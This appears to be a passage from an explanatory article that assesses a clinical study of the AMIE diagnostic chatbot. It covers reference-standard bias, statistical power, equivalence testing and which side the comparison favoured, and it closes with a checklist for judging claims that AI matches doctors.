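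Two people passed the screening but had to leave the study during the chat, one because of a pregnancy and the other because of a mental health problem. In both cases, the reason recorded for the appointment was not what the patient wanted to discuss. Such people could use a public app without any screening. The app's users might also be older or less comfortable with technology than the participants, who had to have a laptop or desktop computer. Half of the participants were under 50, whereas over half of the clinic's urgent visits were by people over 60.

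### Who decided what the patients had

The 56% score is only as reliable as the internists' final diagnoses it was measured against, and no test had confirmed the diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients. The sizes of the study's overlapping subgroups show how the internists reached their diagnoses.

| Basis of the final diagnosis | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| The primary care clinician's judgement alone | 35 |
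| A specialist's judgement, without a test | 17 |
| A test, without a specialist | 32 |
| A test and a specialist | 14 |

When the reference standard is a clinician's presumptive diagnosis, a condition that nobody tested for counts as absent. An AI is then scored as correct if it misses a disease that the clinician also missed, and as wrong if it identifies that disease.

The European pneumonia study shows how large this effect can be, because its researchers X-rayed everyone. The general practitioners did not suspect pneumonia in 2,738 patients, but 99 of those patients had it. Without the X-rays, the records would have shown all of them as free of pneumonia. A tool that also ruled out pneumonia in every one of these patients would have scored 100% despite missing 99 cases, and a tool that identified those cases would have been marked wrong 99 times.

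A symptom-only tool is especially likely to benefit, because a clinician who orders no tests relies heavily on the same history. Both will miss a pneumonia that causes only a mild cough. In the Boston clinic, AMIE's list could also have influenced the reference standard directly. Most clinicians had read the list before they made their diagnosis, so some may have adopted AMIE's suggestion. The internists who later decided the final diagnosis had not seen AMIE's output, but they read those clinicians' notes.

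The eight-week wait removes some of these errors, because a patient with a missed serious infection will usually get worse and return. It helps less with a mild pneumonia that heals by itself, or with a slow disease such as a bowel cancer that first looks like irritable bowel syndrome.

The presumptive diagnoses also prevent a fair comparison between AMIE's 56% and clinicians' accuracy in this study. For 35 patients, the reference standard was the clinician's own diagnosis, so the clinician would have been right by definition.

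### How large a gap the subgroups could miss

If presumptive diagnoses inflate AMIE's measured accuracy, it should have done better on the 52 patients without a confirming test than on the 46 with one. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that accuracy did tend to be higher when the final diagnosis rested purely on the clinician's judgement. Brodeur and colleagues found no significant difference, but a comparison of groups this small could easily miss a substantial one.

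The standard error measures how much the gap between two groups would vary by chance. With an overall accuracy of 56.1%, it is:

Standard error = √(0.561 × 0.439 × (1/46 + 1/52)) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

An observed gap has to be about twice the standard error, or 20 points, to be statistically significant. The true gap has to be about 2.8 times the standard error for a study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant one. The table gives both figures for each of AMIE's scores.

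| Score | All 98 patients | Smallest significant gap | True gap with an 80% chance of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First diagnosis | 56% | 20 points | 28 points |
| Top three | 74.5% | 17 points | 25 points |
| Top seven | 90% | 12 points | 17 points |

Suppose AMIE's first diagnosis was right for 33 of the 52 untested patients (63%) and 22 of the 46 tested ones (48%). The 33 and 22 are invented, but their total of 55 is real. Most people would consider this 16-point gap important, but it would not be statistically significant. The true gap could be anywhere from 35 points in favor of the untested group to 4 points in favor of the tested group. Reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 390 patients in each group, eight times as many as the study had.

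A significant gap would not have proved that presumptive diagnoses caused it, either. Clinicians order tests when they are unsure, so the tested patients were probably harder to diagnose. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test a random sample of the patients whom clinicians would normally have sent home untested. The pneumonia researchers tested all their patients.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

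The same problem affects the main comparison. Of the 98 patients, the reviewers preferred the clinician's list for 18 and AMIE's for 13, which puts the clinicians 5 percentage points ahead. The margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the results are compatible with anything from a 6-point lead for AMIE to a 16-point lead for the clinicians.

To show that two things are equivalent, researchers must decide before the study how large a difference would matter, then show that the true difference is very likely smaller. If they had set that threshold at 10 points here, the study would not have shown equivalence, because a deficit of 16 points remained possible. A small study is more likely than a large one to find no significant difference, so treating that result as proof of equivalence would reward researchers for recruiting too few patients. *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*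 (Yesil, 2026) rightly notes that the study does not establish clinical equivalence.

The adjustment for testing five questions makes this more important. It reduces false alarms by requiring stronger evidence of a difference, but this also makes real differences easier to miss. The p-value of 0.1 for the appropriateness of the plans corresponds to roughly 0.02 before the adjustment, which most researchers would have called significant if they had tested only that question. Four of AMIE's plans but none of the clinicians' received an unfavourable rating for appropriateness.

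*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* reports that AMIE's plans across several visits were "non-inferior" to those of primary care physicians, meaning they were not worse by more than a set margin. The consultations used patient actors, and the physicians again had to use text. This result supports a firmer conclusion than the Boston study does, but about a less realistic situation.

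### Which side the comparison favoured

Brodeur and colleagues argue that their comparison favoured the clinicians. AMIE could not read the patient's medical records, examine the patient or hear their voice. The clinicians could do all of this and also had AMIE's transcript. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses still earned similar ratings, despite its having much less information. They also suggest that AMIE was right to list more diagnoses, because it had less evidence for excluding any, and that the longer lists led to its more expensive plans.

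The transcript may well have helped the clinicians. In the 44 surveys from clinicians who had read it, they rated it helpful for preparing in 33 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 25. The reviewers were therefore often comparing AMIE with clinicians who had AMIE's help, although in 16 of the 60 surveys the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript. The study had no group of patients who skipped the chat, so it can't show how much AMIE helped or support the suggestion in Schaekermann's announcement that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians.

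The opposing argument is that the study understates what an examination contributes. It left out the patients for whom an examination matters most, such as those who might have appendicitis or an ectopic pregnancy. Some appointments were remote, so the clinician could not touch the patient either. As in the old studies of history-taking, ruling out something dangerous would often not have counted in the clinician's favor. If nobody examined or tested for a disease, the reference standard couldn't show that anyone had missed it.

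The extra information may instead have improved the clinicians' plans. A clinician who has seen a normal eardrum or found last month's blood count in the records can leave out a test that AMIE has to recommend. Brodeur and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the clinicians' better scores on cost and practicality, as do Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam. If they are right, part of the gap in scores comes from information that a symptom-only tool lacks, and a better model would not close the whole gap. Some of the gap may also come from the clinicians' knowledge of their clinic, such as which tests it can do on the same day.

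The two arguments are compatible. AMIE did well for a system that had only a conversation, but the study could not measure what the conversation lacked. The results are good evidence for using AMIE to prepare for an appointment, but weak evidence for using it to replace one.

A modest addition to the study could separate the effect of skill from the effect of information. Each clinician would list possible diagnoses after reading only AMIE's interview, with AMIE's diagnoses removed, and again after the appointment. AMIE would also make a second list after receiving the clinician's examination findings and the patient's records, but not the clinician's opinion. Comparing the two early lists would show whether AMIE or the clinicians diagnose better from the same history. Comparing each early list with the later one would show how much the extra information helped the clinicians and AMIE. The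 clinicians would not have chosen the interview questions, so a random half should conduct their own interviews.

### Checklist for a claim that AI matches doctors

1. Write down what each side had when it gave its answer: the history, the records, the examination, the tests and the other side's opinion. If a news report doesn't include this, look in the study's methods.

2. Check whether both could ask questions, and in what form. A doctor who only reads a transcript or types in a chat window is not working as doctors normally do.

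3. Find out who was excluded, and at what stage. A tool tested on patients whom a nurse had already judged safe to wait has not been tested as a replacement for that nurse. Look also for cases that the AI was allowed to decline.

4. Ask how many of the final diagnoses a test confirmed, and whether whoever made them had seen the AI's answer. If most are presumptive, read "accuracy" as "agreement with a clinician".

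5. Make sure that both sides faced the same scoring. An AI's top-seven accuracy is not comparable with a doctor's single diagnosis.

6. If the claim is that there was no difference, look for the margin of error and for a limit that the researchers set in advance. Without them, the study may only have been too small.

7. Count the dangerous conditions among the cases. A study with two heart attacks can't show that a tool recognises heart attacks, however many patients with colds it included.

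8. Match the tested arrangement to the one on offer. If a physician watched every conversation in the study, the result applies to a product that provides a physician to do the same.
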